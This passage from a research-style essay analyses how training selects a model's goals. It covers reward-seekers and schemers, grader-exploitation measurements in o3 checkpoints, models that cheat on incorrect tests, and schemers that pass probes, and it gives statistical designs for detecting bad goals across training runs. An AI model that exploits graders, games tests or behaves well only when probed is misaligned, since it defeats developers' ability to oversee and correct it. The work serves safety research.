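- It may have a patchwork of narrower motivations, such as passing tests in one context and sounding helpful in another, which add up to high reward.

The intended goal is missing from the list because it ties with the others only if the reward is flawless. When a test is wrong, an agent that writes whatever code passes will score higher than one that writes correct code. The free-energy formula gave a rough sense of how small a difference can break a tie. Schemers may also fall short of the maximum reward if they take risks to escape or sabotage safety research and developers train those habits away.

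"Seeks reward" can describe several motivations. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that a model might care about reward over the episode, about how strongly training reinforces each single action, or about being deployed regardless of reward. The post calls all these models fitness-seekers and argues that their risks differ. One test is to credibly offer the model high reward for doing something harmful. A pure reward-seeker accepts, even if it expects the developers to train the tendency out afterwards. A model that wants to be deployed declines, but the test can't distinguish it from a careful schemer or a model with the intended goal, because they decline too.

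Reward does not decide between several candidates, so the framework attributes the choice to "implicit priors", meaning everything other than selection by behavior. A single general motivation may take fewer weights to represent than a patchwork of motivations, which would favor reward-seekers and schemers. The large number of possible long-term goals favors schemers, subject to the reservations above about counting. A bias toward fast computation favors the patchwork most, then reward-seekers, which, unlike schemers, do not have to reason from a distant goal to the current reward. A schemer that pursues reward throughout training may also lose the mechanisms for pursuing anything else. Pretraining on human text, or on descriptions of how the model should behave, may make the intended goal easy for training to find.

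Some of these considerations make scheming seem more likely and others less likely, and nobody has put them on a common scale. We can safely call their combined effect a prior as long as we remember that most of its parts are measurable properties of a training recipe.

### How training amplifies its starting point

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks selection with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. Let T be the share of a model's actions that have some trait. Define the fitness of an action as its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Then one step changes T by

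ΔT = T(1 − T)(w₁ − w₀),

where w₁ is the average fitness of actions with the trait and w₀ that of actions without it. With a fitness gap of 0.1, a trait present in half of all actions gains 2.5 percentage points in a step. A trait present in one action in a thousand gains 0.01 points, and a trait that is absent gains nothing.

The experiment used a finite table of actions and GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task. Reward depended only on an action's quality, not on whether it had the trait. The trait still spread in settings where it was more common among good actions, and declined where it was more common among bad ones. So scheming could spread without being rewarded itself if it tended to accompany competence. The result for absent traits offers limited reassurance about neural networks, because each entry in a table is separate, whereas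 a training step that changes a network's weights can also change behavior the network has never tried.

When two motivations earn exactly the same reward, it is tempting to conclude that training will leave their proportions alone. A toy model by Geodesic, an AI safety research group, shows why that can fail. A policy chooses among actions with probabilities π that depend on adjustable scores θ, and ordinary policy gradient moves each score by

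dθᵢ/dt = πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄),

where rᵢ is the action's reward and r̄ the current average. For two actions A and B with the same reward r, the ratio of their probabilities then obeys

d/dt log(π_A/π_B) = (π_A − π_B)(r − r̄).

As long as some failures remain, r is above the average reward, so whichever action is more likely increases its lead. Suppose A and B earn 1, failure earns 0, and the policy starts with 6% A, 4% B and 90% failure. Solving the equations gives the following.

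| Share of attempts that succeed | A's share of the successes |
|---|---|
| 10% (start) | 60% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 92% |

If A is an aligned way of solving the task and B a misaligned one, the reward curve does not show this shift. Geodesic ran a version in which aligned and misaligned "cognitive patterns" succeed equally often in training, but only the aligned one succeeds off-distribution. Runs with different starting mixtures looked the same throughout training but behaved differently on the new inputs.

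Natural policy gradient, which corrects for how the scores translate into probabilities, removes the factor πᵢ from the update, so the ratio of A to B stays at 60 to 40 throughout. Both methods reach the same reward but with different ratios, which makes this a small example of hidden bias in reinforcement learning.

Chance can also affect the result in the same model, because real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of attempts. When Geodesic simulated this from an exactly even start, some runs ended mostly with A and others mostly with B, depending on which action they happened to sample early. Larger batches and a lower learning rate made the runs differ less. The result therefore depends on the training recipe when the start is lopsided and batches are large, and on the random seed when the start is even and batches are small.

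Amplification can even favor the action with less reward for a while. Suppose honest attempts earn 0.8 on average, because the model cannot solve every task, and exploiting the grader always earns 1. If the model starts with 10% honest attempts, 1% exploits and the rest failures, the first update pushes honesty up almost eight times as hard as exploitation. Once the policy is 95% honest and 5% exploits, the average reward is 0.81 and further training pushes honesty down. A good starting point therefore delays exploitation, but in this example enough training always leads to it.

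It is not yet known how much of this carries over to language models. Geodesic describes the toy model as a source of intuitions and points to an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues (2026). They built language models with known mixtures of behavior and found that reinforcement learning could produce a similar pattern, though the mixtures were artificial.

### Varied training and reward-seeking

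More varied levels helped in the coin game because variety removes proxies that work in only one kind of environment. Variety does not remove goals that earn full reward in every environment, such as seeking reward.

*Physics of RL* puts this into a model. In each environment the expected reward is

R = p·s + (1 − p)·l,

where p is the probability that the model reasons about how to get reward, s is how well it does when it reasons that way, and l is how well it does otherwise, using "local" skills. Training can raise R by making reward-seeking more common or by improving either skill.

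If p is 0.001, s is 0.6 and l is 0.2, and p and l are each a sigmoid function of a parameter trained at the same learning rate, then the push on reward-seeking is about 0.0004 and the push on the local skill is about 0.16. In a single environment, the local skill catches up long before reward-seeking becomes common. But with 1,000 environments, if reward-seeking transfers fully between them and local skills do not transfer at all, the pushes on reward-seeking add up to 0.4, compared with 0.16 for each local skill, so reward-seeking grows faster at first.

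By this rough calculation, halving the starting probability doubles the number of environments needed. That fits the main result of *Physics of RL*, where the boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot of these quantities. Simulations with up to 10,000 different environments gave qualitatively the same result.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions that reward-seeking helps at the start and that it transfers at least as well as the local skills do. Many skills unrelated to reward, such as arithmetic, also transfer widely, and varied training would favor them too. *Physics of RL* also classifies every attempt as either "reward-seeking" or "not", but real reasoning may not fit these two categories. The paper recommends testing the assumptions one by one in small language models built for the purpose.

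Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) aims to replace such arguments with measurements. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal account of the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several reinforcement learning setups. The framework predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Fixed compute matters because adding environments leaves fewer episodes for each one. If a developer spreads 100,000 episodes evenly over 1,000 environments instead of ten, a skill useful in only one environment gets 100 episodes of practice instead of 10,000, while a strategy that works everywhere still gets all 100,000.

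If the prediction holds for large models, it is a clear case of the training recipe determining which goals a model learns. Developers could then estimate the risk of scheming from how varied their training environments are and how often the starting model reasons about reward, without counting possible goals.

### What one run of o3 shows

Højmark and colleagues made the most direct measurement in a large model. They examined several checkpoints (saved versions) from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

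They could not simply tell the model what its grader liked, since models can be suspicious of claims in a prompt. Instead they fine-tuned it on invented articles and textbooks that took the fact for granted. They made two copies of each checkpoint. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and that some other authority prefers ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure was

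grader gap = rate(grader prefers f, authority prefers not-f) − rate(grader prefers not-f, authority prefers f),

where "rate" is how often the model's code has feature f. A copy that learned only about the grader might switch style because it assumed that users shared the grader's taste. Setting the two against each other rules that out.

The gap rose from early to late checkpoints when the grader was set against the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU regulation. It stayed near zero when two of those authorities were set against each other, so the model had not just become more obedient in general. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then could not finish the task without that tool.

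The method passed a reasonable check. The average gap was 86 points in a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its graders, compared with 33 points in the unmodified model.

All the checkpoints come from one run, so differences between seeds cannot explain the trend. But the trend is also little evidence about other seeds, because the checkpoints are successive states of one model and do not count as separate runs. If only a third of runs developed this way, a study of one run would still have a one-in-three chance of finding the trend. We also cannot tell which part of the training recipe was responsible, since nothing in the recipe varied.

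*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to another model, Olmo 3, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Less varied training could explain the different result, but the two models differ in too many other ways to tell. Højmark and colleagues, however, cite Anthropic's reports on two Claude models. In one report, a monitor of the model's internal activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. This suggests that the tendency is not limited to one company's training methods, although a model can be aware of a grader without trying to satisfy it.

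None of this measures scheming directly, because the grader gap does not show why a model seeks reward. *Physics of RL* treats reasoning about reward as a necessary condition for deceptive alignment, since a model that wants to prevent training from changing its goal has to think about what training rewards. A model that only wanted to pass its safety tests before release might be able to do so without reasoning about reward.

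### The risk across ten runs

A 10% probability that a training run produces a schemer could mean that one random seed in ten produces one, or that there is a one-in-ten chance that the training recipe produces schemers under every seed. Carlsmith's estimate of 25% likewise leaves open how much of the risk depends on the seed and how much on the recipe.

For a single run the distinction makes no difference. For ten runs it makes a large one. If the runs are independent, the probability of at least one schemer is

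1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%,

and the probability that all ten are schemers is one in ten billion. If the cause is shared, there is a 10% chance that all ten are schemers and a 90% chance that none is. The expected number of schemers is one in both cases.

Most real situations probably lie in between. Let q be the share of a recipe's seeds that produce schemers. If we are unsure of q, the probability of at least one schemer in ten runs is 1 − E[(1 − q)¹⁰], where E is the average over our uncertainty about q. Each row of the table has an average q of 10%.

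| What we believe about q | At least one schemer in ten | All ten schemers | Second run schemes if the first does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 10% | 65% | 0.00000001% | 10% |
| 20% or 0%, equally likely | 45% | 0.000005% | 20% |
| 80% with probability 1/8, otherwise 0% | 12.5% | 1.3% | 80% |
| 100% with probability 1/10, otherwise 0% | 10% | 10% | 100% |

The last column matters most to a developer who wants one model to monitor another. The chance that the model and its monitor both scheme is 1% if the runs are independent and 10% if they share a cause. In the shared-cause case, a monitor from a second run of the same recipe adds no protection, but one from a different recipe might if the cause is something the two recipes do not share. Copies of one trained model have the same weights, so they count as a single run however many are deployed.

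For the world as a whole, the order of the rows can reverse. If a single schemer could do irreparable harm, independent runs are worse, because every additional run is another chance of producing one. If the harm depends on schemers outnumbering the systems that could catch them, a shared cause is worse. A developer who knows only the 10% cannot tell whether runs are independent or share a cause. The obvious way to find out is to retrain several times with the same recipe, provided that the developer can recognize a schemer.

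## Checking goals across several training runs

A developer who has thoroughly tested one trained model still has to decide how far to trust the next one. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes claims about an artifact, one particular trained model, from claims about the procedure that produced it. Testing one model supports claims about that artifact, but whether it also supports claims about the procedure depends on how training selected the goal.

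If the learned goal depended on the random seed, the next run may produce a different one, so the developer has to examine that model as well. A finding about a goal determined by the training recipe carries over to other runs of the same recipe, but it may not hold after a change of optimizer or input encoding. In the two-weight model, changing the units of one input could reverse the goal that nearly every seed produced.

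How much a clean run lowers a 10% risk of a bad goal in the next run depends on how much of that risk the runs share. If each seed independently has a 10% chance of producing a bad goal, the risk for the next run is still 10% after a thousand clean runs. If all seeds share one outcome, a single clean run reduces the risk to zero, provided the test never misses. In an intermediate case, a developer might think it equally likely that 20% of seeds go wrong or that none do. The risk for the next run is then 8.9% after one clean run and 1.9% after ten.

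### What a set of clean runs establishes

A developer who does not want to assume anything about the rate can still put a limit on it. If a share q of a recipe's seeds produce the bad goal, n independent runs will all be clean with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this probability falls to 5%:

q_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the rate |
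|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Medical researchers face the same problem when no patient in a small trial has a serious side effect. They often use 3/n to approximate the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence, which gives 30% for ten patients. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* points out that an exact formula also works at other confidence levels. For ten clean runs, the upper limit at 99% confidence is 37%.

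These bounds assume that the test recognizes every bad goal. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no side effects does not show that a treatment has none, and advises readers to check how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the test catches only a share s of the models with the bad goal, clean runs limit s × q, and the bound on q is the original bound divided by s. Ten clean runs with a test that catches half of the bad models leave a bound of 52%. If a schemer recognizes every probe and behaves well on it, s is zero, and no number of clean runs gives a bound.

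Testing the same models for longer cannot make up for having too few of them. *The FID Lottery* scored 25 image generators, trained from different seeds, on ten separate batches of images each. The standard deviation between generators was 3.2 times the standard deviation between batches from one generator. Scoring more images from each generator would reduce only the variation between batches. The standard deviation between generators stayed at about 1% to 2% of the average score even with larger models and longer training. The score measures image quality, so these figures do not apply to goals, but the reasoning does, because probing one model more often measures that model more precisely without showing how much goals vary between runs.

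### Runs that share a cause

The table also assumes independent runs. Runs of one recipe share whatever bias the recipe has, so they resemble each other more than runs of different recipes do. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups, here between recipes. With k recipes and m seeds of each, the runs carry as much information about the average rate across recipes as

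n_eff = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. For 5 recipes, 20 seeds each and a correlation of 0.5, that is 100/10.5, or about 9.5. Adding seeds barely helps, because five recipes with this correlation can never be worth more than 5/0.5 = 10 independent runs. Ten recipes with ten seeds each would be worth 18, for the same number of runs.

If all 100 runs were clean and independent, the bound would be 3%. With 9.5 effective runs, it is about 27%. The 27% is rough because n_eff is exact for the precision of an average, but the chance of seeing no bad runs also depends on how the rate of bad runs varies between recipes. If the rates follow a beta distribution, a common model for proportions that vary between groups, the bound is about 16%.

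The right figure depends on what the developer trains next. If the next run uses one of the five recipes, the 20 clean runs of that recipe are independent draws from it and put an upper bound of 14% on its rate, whatever the correlation is. If the next run uses a new recipe, the correlation matters, and the calculation also assumes that the new recipe is no more unusual than the five already tested. A developer who had trained all 100 runs with a single recipe would have a bound of 3% for that recipe, but for a new recipe those runs would count as only about two independent runs.

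### Disagreement and agreement between seeds

If two models trained with the same recipe reach the same training score but act differently on a test input, the training data did not determine what to do on that input, or did so too weakly to affect the score. A developer can find such inputs without knowing the right answers by giving all the models many unfamiliar situations and looking for those where the models act differently. People can then decide what the model should do in these cases and add examples to the training data. The developer should also run each model several times on the same input, because randomness in one model's answers can look like a disagreement between training runs.

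Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence about whether the data settled the goal. In the original coin game, agents from several seeds ran past the coin, even though the data had not settled the goal. The runs shared their data, encoding, architecture and optimizer, so any bias in these affected all of them. A few runs can also miss a minority outcome by chance. If 10% of seeds learn a different goal, there is a 35% chance that ten runs will all learn the majority goal.

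Agreement between runs that use different training recipes is better evidence than agreement between runs that share one, but it only helps rule out biases that the recipes don't share. Abbe and colleagues found a preference for low-degree functions in several architectures, so a network might learn the same wrong rule after a switch from one of these to another.

### A design that separates noise from bias

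To tell seed noise from recipe bias, a developer needs several seeds within each recipe and several recipes. The experiment could go as follows:

1. List the parts of the recipe that may change before the next model, such as the optimizer and the encoding, and form every combination of them. This crossing matters because one choice can change the effect of another. In the two-weight model, whether gradient descent or sign descent produced the safer agent depended on the units.
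2. Train each combination with the same set of seeds, so that runs of different recipes start from the same weights and see the data in the same order wherever possible.
3. Stop all the runs at the same training loss.
4. Score every run on the same probe inputs, for both the intended goal and the proxy goal.

Let B be the variance of the recipes' average scores and W the average variance among runs of the same recipe. Then

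seed variance ≈ W and recipe variance ≈ B − W/m.

The subtraction is necessary because averages over m seeds would differ a little even if all the recipes had the same underlying rate. Suppose five recipes, each with 20 seeds, produce the proxy goal in 18, 17, 10, 3 and 2 runs. Scoring each run as 1 or 0 gives B = 0.141 and W = 0.144. The recipe variance is then 0.134, and the correlation is 0.134/(0.134 + 0.144) = 0.48. If every recipe had produced the proxy goal in about ten runs, the recipe variance would be near zero. If all 100 runs had the proxy goal, both variances would be zero, and the experiment could not show whether the data or a shared bias was responsible.

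Five recipes give only a rough estimate of the variance between recipes, no matter how many seeds each has. Each recipe needs at least two seeds, because W can't be estimated from one. Li and colleagues' bracket experiment used this design, with 18 recipes and 15 runs of each.

Using the same seeds in every training recipe can make differences between recipes much easier to detect. Sellam and colleagues pretrained BERT 25 times and used each copy in a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to. The correlation between the system's choices and the actual gender balance of occupations ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across pretraining seeds, although accuracy hardly varied (62.6% ± 1.2 points). They then trained each copy further on text with the gendered pronouns swapped at random, after which the correlations ranged from 0.0 to 0.4. The two ranges overlap, but comparing each copy before and after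 the extra training showed an average drop of 0.16 (p = 0.001).

The probes are a sample too. When Sellam and colleagues compared these models with 25 others that had seen swapped text throughout pretraining, the correlation was lower by another 0.064. The p-value was 0.005 when they treated the 60 occupations in the test as fixed, but 0.13 when they allowed for the fact that other occupations might have given a different result. Their method, the Multi-Bootstrap, repeatedly draws random sets of seeds and test items, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. A developer who wants to draw conclusions about a goal in general, not just about behavior on 60 particular probes, should resample both the seeds and the probes.

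### Counting runs instead of answers

Researchers often have hundreds of answers from each model but only a few models. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to prevent the broad misalignment that can follow when a model learns to exploit its grader. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 invented documents that described such exploits as a helpful way to find flaws. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding problems with incorrect tests, and it learned to cheat. The model ended up more misaligned than models trained without the documents.

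The error bars in their main comparison came from evaluation samples pooled across the four or five runs in each condition, which they note can understate the variation between runs. They therefore repeated the analysis with one score per run. The four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Nine scores can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, and only one of these puts the four highest scores together, so the p-value is 1/126, or 0.008.

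The main result held up, and its p-value was the smallest possible with this many runs. With three runs per condition, even a perfect separation would have given a p-value of 0.1, because there are only 20 ways to divide the runs between the conditions and two of them are equally extreme in opposite directions. The four runs with documents also appear to start from the same document-trained model. If so, the test cannot separate the effect of the documents from chance variation in that one stage of training.

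In the study, after training on the documents but before reinforcement learning, the model's answers supported exploiting graders, even when it was challenged. A developer who tested the model only at that point would have concluded that the documents had worked. Evidence gathered before a model's last stage of training may therefore not apply to the same model afterwards, let alone to another run.

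### Choosing the best seed

If runs differ, a developer might train ten models and keep the one that scores best on the probes. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, tested whether a similar choice is reliable. A classifier is certifiably robust on an image if a program can prove that no pixel change smaller than a given size alters its answer. Le and Cao trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits and ten to detect frost in pictures of Mars, then tried to prove robustness on 100 images for each network.

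The digit networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points, but at one size of change their certified robustness had a standard deviation of 28.9 points around a mean of 54.3%. Le and Cao then split the 100 images in half and checked whether the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. For digits the correlation was at least 0.966, so choosing the best seed would have worked. For Mars frost it ranged from 0.31 to 0.83, depending on the size of the change.

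The low correlation of 0.31 is uncertain because it comes from only ten networks, and it is compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.8. Each half also had only 50 images, so part of the apparent luck may be noise in the test. But a developer with few probes faces the same uncertainty and cannot know in advance whether a problem is like the digits or like the frost. At a correlation of 0.31, a network that scores one standard deviation above average on the first set should score only about 0.3 standard deviations above average on the second. A developer who chooses a model for its score on some probes therefore needs to test it again on others.

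Choosing the run with the best score should work better when runs fall into distinct groups, because a fresh test of the same kind should then place the chosen run in the same group. If the runs are spread evenly, the best score is more likely to be partly luck.

### The cost of repeating pretraining

Few developers can afford to repeat a full training run even once. Each of the 25 BERT models took about four and a half days to train on 16 specialized chips, and BERT is tiny by current standards. The largest models in *PolyPythias* have 410 million weights. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) studies brief training on artificial data before ordinary pretraining. Because of the cost, it relies on single runs for its main experiments and repeats only one setup, a model with 3 billion weights, using three seeds. The effect of the artificial data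 on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points across those seeds, so a single run could have suggested either harm or benefit. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* notes that comparisons across seeds are rare even for fine-tuning, which costs far less.

Most checks therefore start from one pretrained model and repeat only the fine-tuning. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, measured how much this can miss. They pretrained 278 small transformers, differing only in their seeds, on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Half of the examples also defined invented places by their coordinates, but none gave the coordinates of the 5,175 cities, so the models had to infer those cities' locations from the statements. They then fine-tuned each model to compute angles between lines joining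 pairs of cities. The cities in each fine-tuning example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the off-distribution test mixed the two groups.

The final pretraining losses of all 278 models lay within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 7% to 50%. To compare the effects of the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen pretrained models with ten seeds each. The pretraining seed accounted for 73.6% of the variance in accuracy. This share is also the correlation between runs from the same pretrained model, so ten such runs provide only as much information as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.736), or about 1.3, independent full runs.

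Results from such repeats can look reassuringly consistent. Yang and Park tried 14 fine-tuning seeds, and one of the poor models scored between 5% and 10% on all of them, while one of the best scored between 34% and 45%. Two developers, each testing one of these models, would both have found little variation between seeds but reached opposite conclusions about the same training recipe. They could not have detected the problem from the pretraining loss, since only 2 of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalized well.

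Yang and Park combined the initial weights of ten seeds with the data orders of all ten, and pretrained a model for each new pair. A seed's original score didn't predict how well its weights did with other data orders, or how well its data order did with other weights. The good seeds therefore didn't have starting weights that would work with any data order.

The experiment measured a skill in small models trained on artificial data, so the 73.6% may not apply to goals or to large language models. For comparison, Yang and Park took ten versions of a 410-million-weight Pythia model, each pretrained from a different seed, and taught them facts about invented people and cities. Accuracy on questions that required combining two facts in a new way ranged from 30% to 54%. Other evidence suggests that fine-tuned models depend heavily on the model they started from. Zhang and colleagues could predict,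 from a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning, how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Runs that start from the same model share whatever produced those activations.

Repeating only the fine-tuning is therefore enough for a developer who keeps the same pretrained model, but not for one who pretrains a new model, even with the same recipe. Developers can partly address this by repeating the whole process with small models to measure how much the pretraining seed matters, though its effect may differ in larger models.

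### Reading a model's internals

Developers who can do only a few training runs can try to learn more from each one. One way is to infer a model's goal from its internal activations. Because this method examines a particular model, it would be useful even if the random seed entirely determined the goal. It might also help with a model that can detect tests, since it need not rely on the model's behavior. In the bracket task, Li and colleagues could often use a model's attention patterns on ordinary strings to predict which rule it would follow off-distribution.

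Yang and Park tried something similar before fine-tuning. For each pretrained model, they fitted a simple linear formula that estimated the answer to the new task from the model's activations, using only the kind of examples that would appear in fine-tuning. The 10% of models with the most accurate formulas included 7 of the 15 that later generalized well, compared with one or two expected by chance, but missed the other eight. Simpler summaries of the activations' geometry barely predicted which models would generalize well.

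Comparing internals can also reveal differences that comparing outputs misses. Yang and Park trained two poor models to imitate the outputs of a good one on pretraining text. The poor models' most likely next token then matched the good model's 83% to 84% of the time, up from 81%, but after fine-tuning they generalized as badly as before. When Yang and Park pulled the activations in one layer toward those of the good model, and kept doing so during fine-tuning, accuracy on the mixed examples rose to 27% and 28%. Two runs can produce similar outputs and still respond differently to the same later training.

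Methods that infer a model's goal from its internals make mistakes, and developers can estimate how often only by using models whose goals they already know. They could build such models by, for example, training some agents on levels where only the intended goal earns reward and others on levels where only the proxy does. They should then test the method on models trained with new seeds and new recipes that were not used to develop it. A method that works only on the recipe used to develop it may make the same mistakes in every run of a new recipe, and checking more seeds will not reveal them.
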